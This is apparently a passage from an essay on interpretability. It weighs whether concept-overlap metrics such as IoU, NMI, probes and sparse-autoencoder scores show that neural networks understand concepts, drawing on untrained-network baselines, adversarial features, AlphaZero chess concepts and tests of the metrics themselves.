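Someone who takes overlap as evidence of understanding can reply that people would fail some of these tests. Many people could say little about the spleen except that it is an organ, yet they have some concept of it. If a surgeon removed a small piece of brain tissue that responded to wheels, and the patient still recognised every wheel, few would conclude that the tissue had never represented wheels. Beckmann and Queloz point out that people also rely heavily on shortcuts and competing mental processes, but they think people have a distinctive ability to override these.

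This is a good objection to treating the conditions as requirements, but not all of their defenders treat them that way. Harding calls the three criteria building blocks, not necessary and sufficient conditions, and says that support for a claim about representation comes in degrees. Yetman argues only that his four conditions are jointly sufficient, so something that fails one of them might still be a representation. The objection is weaker in the case of the idle channel, because if a person's supposed concept of a wheel made no difference to anything they said, did or thought, there would be little reason to say they had it.

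A high overlap score might also be evidence of understanding without proving it. If every model that understands wheels has a high score for "wheel", then a high score can't make understanding less likely. The rarer high scores are among models that don't understand wheels, the stronger the evidence.

It is doubtful that every model that understands a concept would have a single unit with a high score for it. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may carry what it represents in several kinds of internal structure and in several formats, so a single unit may be the wrong thing to measure. If models that understand wheels usually spread the evidence over many channels, a high IoU for one channel might be no evidence of understanding, or even slight evidence against it. Understanding more plausibly requires information about wheels somewhere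 in a layer, which is what a probe tests for. But that test is much easier to pass, so a good result is likely to be weaker evidence.

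## The case that human concepts are the wrong standard

Both views described so far start from a list of concepts that people have named. On a third view, that list is the wrong standard, because a network might divide the world into other categories, match nothing on the list, and still be very good at its task. Its low score would then show only that it doesn't use our categories.

### Concepts missing from the labels

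Suppose a unit responds only to handles, and the labels include "cup", "suitcase", "door" and "bicycle" but not "handle". The unit is active on 400 pixels, 100 on each kind of object, and each kind of object covers 3,000 pixels. Its IoU with "cup" is 100 / (400 + 3,000 − 100), or 0.03, and the same for the other three. All four scores are below network dissection's threshold of 0.04, so the method would count the unit as detecting nothing. If someone added "handle" to the labels, the unit's highest IoU would rise to 1, although the network hadn't changed.

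Handles are an easy case because people have a word for them, and methods that label units with free text would probably find it. But these methods can't name a category that people have no word for. Freiesleben makes this point about TCAV, which uses examples of a concept to test whether the concept influences a network's answers. TCAV can't reveal that a network relies on a non-human concept, because a researcher would first have to supply examples of that concept. NMI gives slightly more of a hint, since any clustering that the labels leave unexplained could reflect unnamed categories, but it could equally be noise.

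Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes by detecting shoelaces, as a person might, or by detecting a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people hardly notice. He speculates that people don't use most of the concepts that are useful for prediction alone.

### Patterns that people do not notice

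Some evidence for such concepts comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that do predict the right answer, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

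In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker could make:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ears are plausibly a robust feature of cats, because slight changes to each pixel can't remove them. A faint texture may be useful without being robust.

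To test whether networks learn from non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and randomly picked a new class for each one. They altered each image just enough for a trained network to assign it to the new class, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. So the alterations contained information about what real cats look like.

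The alterations might have included some visible features. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore gave every image of one class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They argue that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on non-robust features.

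Later work made these features look less like a rival set of concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels. They measured how well a linear probe could recover the classes. Under the least favourable method, robust features gave 79% of the accuracy achieved with the original CIFAR-10 images, and non-robust features gave 31%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training. These features were extracted from ordinary classifiers, so other training methods may produce their own. But the robust features also came from classifiers, and they transferred well.

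Researchers also disagree about how many adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one.

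The explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained small networks to store 100 artificial features in 20 numbers. Networks trained to withstand attacks dropped exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had designated as non-robust, which also reduced superposition. However, Elimadi had made those features 30 times fainter than the rest, so their loss isn't surprising.

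People can also see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most of the images.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a better example for the third view because it plays chess better than any person and never studied human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

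They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it chose with the activations z⁻ along worse ones. They then looked for a direction v in the space of activations that satisfied

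minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

The constraint requires the chosen continuation to have at least as much of the concept as the rejected one throughout. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours directions that involve few activations. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues discarded most of the concepts they found. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, and kept the concept only if that version learned more from the examples than from random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept's direction better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. The second test shows that a concept is more typical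 of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but a person may still have thought of it.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
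|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and each of them improved. But no comparison group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may have come from learning that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves, or from easier puzzles in the second test.

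In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and solved none of four puzzles on that concept before the training and two of four afterwards. The training did not seem to teach another concept, which involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training and missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

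The bishop concept was related to standard chess concepts such as space and recapture. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it applies to a position. A test against a list of standard concepts might therefore find partial matches with several of them and miss the idea that combines them. By Freiesleben's definition, the idea becomes a human concept once a grandmaster can use and explain it, so some of what the scores miss may be concepts that people haven't learned yet.

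### Human categories in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have ample opportunity to learn human categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 of them against three classic psychology studies from the 1970s. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

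Shani and colleagues clustered the items by their activations, using as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which corrects for chance. AMI averaged about 0.45 for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

These figures need some caution because the breakdown by study in the appendix gives much lower AMIs for the input layer, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The breakdown also lists negative NMI values, which are impossible, so at least part of it is wrong. It is fairly safe to conclude that some models group items roughly as people do, but the exact level of agreement is uncertain.

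The match on typicality was weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's activations were to those for the name of its category, and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. These are the results for the input layer:

| Model | 1973 ratings | 1975 ratings | 1978 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
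| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the layer where CLIP's clusters best matched the human categories, its correlation with the 1973 ratings fell from 0.53 to 0.13. AMI could not have shown this, because a model that puts all the birds in one cluster gets a perfect score even if it treats the penguin as the most typical bird.

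Similarity between two words' activations may be a poor measure of what a model knows about typicality, however. Tests of what models write give a more mixed picture, in which how human a model's concepts look depends heavily on the task. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average, against a ceiling of about 0.87. When models generated properties of concepts instead, the best reached only about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared ratings of 766 words and found that larger models were closer to people, though not equally on every dimension.

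### Whether people are inefficient

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by compression. They score any grouping C of the items X with

L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C) is the mutual information between items and clusters. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β is the weight given to D, here set to 1. A lower L means a better balance between keeping categories simple and keeping their members similar. The models' own clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

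But they measure D in the model's own space of activations, which gives the model's clusters a large advantage. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so D is 0.25. A person who cares about some other property might pair 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, so D is 25. Both groupings have an I of 1 bit, which gives an L of 1.25 for the model and 26 for the person. K-means chooses clusters to make D small in this space, so human categories were almost bound to score worse. Human categories might score better than the model's clusters in a space built from human judgements.

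For colour words, at least, research supports that suspicion. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) found that colour names across languages are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) gave language models random colour-naming systems and had them repeatedly learn the systems and pass them on. The systems became more efficient, as they do with people, although only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of human trade-offs.

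Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (r = −0.20). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.7 to 0.4. Conklin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, report that how close a model's compression is to optimal predicts its performance on many benchmarks. The two papers measure compression differently, so their results don't directly conflict, but Shani and colleagues' null result is weak evidence that compression is unrelated to ability.

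Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the test with sparse autoencoders, which might reveal human categories that ordinary activations hide. They counted how many active features two words shared. The features recovered human categories no better than the original activations did, and their correlations with typicality were around zero. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, but they suggest that features people can interpret individually need not combine to form a human category.

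### Why people still need their own concepts

The main reply to the third view is that someone who wants to check whether a driving system reacts to pedestrians has to use the concept of a pedestrian. If the system's own categories have no names, a person can measure how well it drives but can't easily tell what it is reacting to or predict when it will fail. Freiesleben suggests that it may sometimes be worth forcing networks to rely on the features people use, for safety and because people understand those features.

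Many tasks also require human categories. A model that takes instructions from people has to interpret "bird" as they do, and a driving system has to stop for anyone who is legally a pedestrian. Such a system may also use other categories, and may derive the human ones from them when needed, but it will fail if it can't track the human ones at all. AlphaZero doesn't have to track king safety, because the concept isn't part of the rules of chess.

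Human concepts are the right standard for only some claims about what a network understands. A network that has not learned to distinguish wheels from other discs doesn't understand wheels, even if its own category is more useful, but it may still understand something about vehicles.

### What high and low scores are worth

A high score shows that this part of the network matches these labels, but a low score has several possible causes. The network may have learned nothing relevant, spread the concept over many units, or used a category that the labels lack. How much evidence either result gives about understanding depends on the kind of test. The percentages in the table below are invented, and the last column shows how each result would change the probability that a model understands "wheel", starting from 50%.

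| Test for "wheel" | Result | Models that understand | Models that don't | Chance of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | High | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Best single unit | Low | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| Probe on a whole layer | High | 98% | 60% | 62% |
| Probe on a whole layer | Low | 2% | 40% | 5% |

With these figures, a high score is more informative than a low one for a single unit, because a model can understand wheels without having a wheel unit. The reverse is true for a probe, because a model could hardly understand wheels without having any information about them. A low probe score would be weaker evidence if the labels were poor or if a weighted sum couldn't extract the information.

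Neither kind of low score is much evidence about understanding in general. For example, AlphaZero could beat whoever wrote a chess manual even if it scored zero on every concept in the manual.

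## Would the score be high anyway? Untrained networks, label sets and metrics

A high score is evidence of understanding only if models without understanding rarely reach it. Nobody knows how often most such models do, but it is easy to measure for networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any score they get for "wheel" can be reached without learning. Measuring a concept's score on such a network is called an untrained baseline.

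### Interpretable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of several random versions. In one version they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. They also used the models before any training.

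As a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token appeared. The input for the word "dog" was therefore different each time, so there should have been nothing to find.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

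In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the 70-million-parameter model, and earlier work on one-layer models had found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones. This pattern is inconvenient because people most want to understand large models.

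Heap and colleagues found that a different measurement, the entropy of each feature's activation, did separate the trained models from the random ones. This entropy measures how widely the activation is spread over different tokens in the examples that activate the feature most. It is 0 bits for a feature that responds only to "dog" and 2 bits for one that responds equally to "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "terrier". In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

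High entropy is not enough by itself, because the control had the highest entropy, and its features responded to tokens with nothing in common. The trained model differs in that its features cover many tokens and still have accurate descriptions. In a random model, "the word 'dog'" may be a perfectly accurate description of a feature, and that description gets full credit. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models.

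### A wider gap on labelled concepts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. Linear probes used the model's activations to identify such things as the profession in a biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. They were 94% accurate when the model had its trained weights and 84% accurate when its weights were random.

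The random network scores 84% on these tasks and the trained network scores 94%. If guessing would get 50%, the random network achieves 34 of the 44 points that the trained network gains over guessing, but it makes mistakes on 16% of the examples instead of 6%. A score of 84% is therefore almost no evidence of learning, though 94% is some evidence. The baseline is high because individual words often reveal the answer. A biography that mentions "patients" and "teeth" is probably a dentist's, and a probe can pick up those words after they have passed through random weights.

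The autoencoders themselves showed a clearer difference when Karvonen and colleagues limited the probe to a few features, which is called sparse probing. Those trained on the real model did significantly better, while those trained on the random model did about as well as probing the activations directly, or worse. On automatic descriptions, the real model was only slightly ahead, perhaps partly because the description test is easy. The judge receives fourteen passages, ten chosen at random and four that activate the feature. If none of the random ones activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

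One test even favoured the random model. It removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as dentists, and checks whether this damages the probe for dentists more than the probes for other professions. Karvonen and colleagues warned against treating this result as a flaw in the test, because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), gives more reason to doubt the test. Chanin found that its scores fell as autoencoders learned, at least when it removed 50 or more features. On artificial data with known features, its score at the standard setting did not correlate with how well an autoencoder had recovered them.

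Sparse probing tracked true recovery much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the autoencoders had room to represent. The gap between trained and random models on sparse probing is therefore easier to trust than the reversed gap on the other test.

### Autoencoders that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a fully trained language model, Gemma-2-2B in most of their tests, but left parts of the autoencoder untrained. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, training could change the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity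 of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

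These results are less damaging than they look, because most of them come from the soft-frozen version. With a completely frozen decoder, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and causal editing to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had description scores above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder is not very random, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations at this point, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

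Sparse probing is the exception. One autoencoder with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as its fully trained counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this happens because the dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so some will correlate with any concept by chance. The test may also be too noisy to detect small differences. Chanin repeated it with different random seeds on another autoencoder for the same layer, and calculated that the scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random autoencoders could therefore be real but too small to detect reliably from single runs.

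This shows that a good score for an autoencoder's features may depend little on what the autoencoder learned. The language model itself was trained, however, so we can't tell from this what an untrained network would score.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

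*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because several of its main methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. In one demonstration, several patterns in the activations of a BERT model with random weights correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. These correlations are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests, like the one in the permutation tests on single neurons. Results that are far above chance but no better than a random network's are harder to deal with.

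For those, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on the trained network and then again on B randomised copies. If b of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If a trained network beats all 20 of its random copies, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which just passes the usual 5% level. If two of the copies matched it, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14. The test takes little compute for methods that analyse a finished network, because the copies need no training.

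The paper compared trained networks with random copies on three probing tasks, using 100 copies for each. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing on the sentiment of film reviews, but none was reliably better than the random copies, although later layers came closer. On identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better than the random copies. In the third task, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced that to 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

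BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech because, as the paper points out, much of that information enters with the tokens and survives the random layers. The right baseline depends on the claim. Guessing is the right baseline to test whether the activations contain information about nouns. A random network is better to test whether the network learned to identify nouns, because it shows what information would be there without training.

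Different kinds of randomisation test different things. Randomising one block of layers tests what that block adds, and shuffling the labels tests whether the score could have arisen by chance. Rotating the activations, as Bau and colleagues did with their scene classifier, tests whether concepts line up with individual units.

*The Dead Salmons* calls its own test a low bar. Its more fundamental criticism is that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well. For example, if every dark disc in the test photographs is a wheel, scoring higher than a thousand random networks would not help anyone choose between the labels "wheel" and "dark disc". Adding photographs of other dark discs, such as frying pans, would help.

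### Why random weights preserve concepts

Random weights scramble their input, but they scramble it in the same way every time. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with an input x that is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where D holds the direction of each feature. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features have the same strengths as before but new directions. An autoencoder that could find the features in x can also find them in Wx, unless W merges different directions. The control lacked this regularity because "dog" had a new embedding every time.

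Real networks also apply activation functions, which the equation leaves out. In small experiments with random two-layer networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that the networks preserve the structure of the input and may make it look sparser, including when the input is pure noise. They do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

If preservation is the main cause, a random network should do well on concepts that are close to the surface of the input and badly on others. A 2024 study of models trained on chess games, which Heap and colleagues cite, provides some support for this, as it found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Recognizing that a knight is attacking two pieces at once takes more than a single move, while one word is often enough to identify the topic of a text. A probe for "knight fork" would therefore have a lower untrained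 baseline than a probe for "dentist", and a good score on it would be stronger evidence of learning.

### What this implies for IoU and NMI

The experiments on Pythia, Gemma and BERT did not measure IoU or NMI, and image classifiers differ from language models in many ways. But the explanation based on preserved structure applies to any network, and it has different consequences for the two scores.

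Of the two metrics, NMI is more likely to be high for an untrained network. It depends on which images have similar activations, and a random network tends to give similar images similar activations. For example, in a set of 50 dog photographs and 50 cat photographs, 40 of the dogs but only 10 of the cats might be on grass. A random network that separated green photographs from the rest would produce two clusters that are each 80% pure. Its NMI would be 0.28, even if it didn't respond to the animals at all.

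AMI's chance correction does not help, because it compares the clusters with shuffled ones, and shuffling destroys the connection between dogs and grass. The random network's AMI would still be 0.27. A researcher could instead subtract the random network's score in the same way that AMI subtracts chance. If a trained network had an NMI of 0.65 on these photographs, its corrected score would be (0.65 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.51. Rotating the activations would be useless as a baseline, because rotation preserves the distances between images and K-means would find the same clusters.

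Whether an untrained network would get a high IoU score depends on the concept. Because each unit has its own cut-off, even a random unit has an active region, and network dissection always finds some label that fits it best. That label could be a colour if the unit responds most strongly to one colour. This is likely in the first layer, where each channel is a weighted sum of red, green and blue values. A colour that covers 9% of the pixels passes the 0.04 threshold if about 73% of the unit's active area lies on it, which might well happen with a random channel.

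A random channel seems unlikely to match buses as well as the best trained units do, because those units' IoUs are dozens of times what an unrelated unit would get. The rotated scene classifier gives a rough idea of how well arbitrary units can do. It kept a fifth of its unique detectors, but its activations came from a trained network, so an untrained network would probably have fewer. A high IoU for a small object with no distinctive colour is therefore good evidence that the network learned something, while a match with "brown" is weak evidence.

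### The same network on different images

A concept score also depends on the choice of test images, which doesn't affect what the network learned. Suppose a unit responds to dark discs. In a set of 1,000 street photographs, it is active in 100, of which 90 show wheels, and inactive in ten others that show wheels. Counting whole photographs, its IoU for "wheel" is 90 / 110, or 0.82. If we add 1,000 photographs of kitchens and the unit responds to frying pans in 300 of them, the IoU falls to 90 / 410, or 0.22.

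Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that this problem arises in practice. When they changed the set of labelled images, concept-based methods could give very different explanations of the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as evidence that such explanations are inconsistent. It also cites later studies in which autoencoder features often failed to carry over to new settings.

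Network dissection is especially sensitive to the choice of test images because it counts every unit as active on a fixed share of their total area. If the images contain nothing that a unit normally responds to, the method lowers the unit's cut-off until the unit is active on 0.5% of the area. This may be why a unit in a network for bird species matched "pool table".

Language models have the same problem. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text suggested a clear concept, but those from another collection suggested a completely different one. This is a reason to use more than one collection. Oikarinen and colleagues think the illusion also arose because the study looked only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. For example, the strongest activations of a neuron for words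 with a certain ending might be mostly on place names in one collection and mostly on surnames in another. Checking whether other place names or surnames also activate it would expose the mistake in either collection.

### The "pet" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues based a test of the metrics on this point. They imagine a neuron that responds only to pets, and six images showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The table compares four possible labels for it.

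| Label | Share of active images that show the concept | Share of images with the concept that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They call the two shares recall and precision, although some researchers swap the names. Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. IoU is the only one of the three measures that is higher for "pet" than for all the other labels.

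The people who rated network dissection's labels saw only the image patches that most activated each unit. Their votes therefore roughly measured recall, or how well a label covered those patches, so a broad label like "animal" would have scored as well as a narrower one like "pet".

The missing-labels test starts with the right concept for a unit and deletes half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. A metric passes if its score drops by at least 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. Of the 18 metrics they tried, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 passed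 everything. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two shares over all possible cut-offs.)

| Metric | Real units whose score fell with missing labels | Real units whose score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
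| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | inconclusive |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one input out of 1,000, deleting half of its labels changes only 0.05% of all labels, so accuracy, which counts every input equally, falls from 1 to 0.9995, a drop too small to notice. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because it ignores the many inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose features are inactive nearly all the time.

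The choice of inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. Correlation passes when researchers use all the inputs, but it fails the extra-labels test when half of them are the inputs that activate the unit most and the rest are random, a common shortcut for language models. Generated images cause the opposite problem, because they are labelled with the concept in the prompt, while the ordinary images beside them may show the same concept without a label. Methods that use generated images therefore tend to rely on metrics that ignore missing labels. LINE's score of 0.95 comes from a benchmark of this kind, where "red bus" can score as well as "bus" for a unit that responds to all buses, so the score doesn't show that LINE's labels are broad enough.

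The one metric based on mutual information had mixed results. Versions of it choose the labels in MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. It looks at the inputs where the unit is active and adds up

log c − λ log μ

where c is the probability that the input shows the concept and μ is the average of c over all inputs. As in MILAN's formula, the second term is a penalty, in this case on common concepts. With λ at zero, only the active inputs count, and "animal" is as good a label for the pet neuron as "pet". With a larger λ, "animal" loses because animals are in all six images. On simulated units the metric passed both tests, but on real units extra labels lowered the score only 58.8% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against it, because the right λ is hard to choose in practice. Two of them had developed CLIP-Dissect.

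NMI was not among the 18 metrics, and it normally applies to a whole layer. But ConceptTracer uses it for single neurons, and the simulated tests are easy to work out for that case. For a unit that is active on exactly the 1% of inputs that show its concept, deleting half of the labels lowers the NMI from 1 to about 0.56, and doubling them instead lowers it to about 0.55. So NMI passes the simulated tests on perfect units, as the pointwise metric did, and it has no λ to choose, but it could do worse on real units.

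In a separate test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concept was known, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, and measured how consistently each metric ranked right labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1 scored 0.81, the mutual-information metric 0.80 and recall 0.67. IoU probably scores lower than correlation because it treats a unit as either active or inactive and ignores how strongly it responds.

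A metric can pass all these tests and still give a high score to an untrained network, because the tests only compare labels for a given unit. If a unit in an untrained network responds to everything blue and nothing else, "blue" is the right label for it, and a good metric should give that label a high score.

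## Do the scores follow accuracy?

An untrained network may have a unit that matches "blue" almost perfectly, but it can't classify photographs. If trained networks learn concepts because those concepts are useful, networks that match more concepts should usually perform better. Treating overlap as evidence of understanding depends on something like this being true. Accuracy isn't the same as understanding, so a link between overlap scores and accuracy would be only modest support. But if two equally accurate networks can have very different scores, the scores must partly reflect something other than how well a network does its task.

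### One classifier, two sets of axes

The scene classifier whose activations Bau and colleagues rotated is a case where this can be proved. Let f(x) be the 256 activations before the rotation Q, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the answer is g(f(x)). The later layers can undo the rotation with its transpose Qᵀ, because QᵀQ = I, the matrix that leaves everything as it was:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

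g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, even though the number of unique detectors drops by 80%. Bau and colleagues conclude that accuracy neither guarantees nor requires interpretability, as they measure it.

The unit scores fall because every new unit is a mixture of all 256 old ones. The squared weights in each row of Q add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. A unit for lamps then typically contributes about a sixteenth of its activity to each new unit, and the other 255 units contribute similar shares. The new unit's strongest activations are therefore unlikely to fall mainly on lamps.

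NMI doesn't change at all if the clusters come from K-means, which uses only distances. For any two lists of activations u and v,

‖Qu − Qv‖² = (u − v)ᵀQᵀQ(u − v) = ‖u − v‖²

Suppose a photograph of a lamp has the activations (1, 0) and a photograph of a bed has (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), but they stay √2 apart. The cluster centres rotate along with the points, so every photograph stays in the same cluster. A linear probe isn't affected either, because rotating its weights in the same way gives the same weighted sum.

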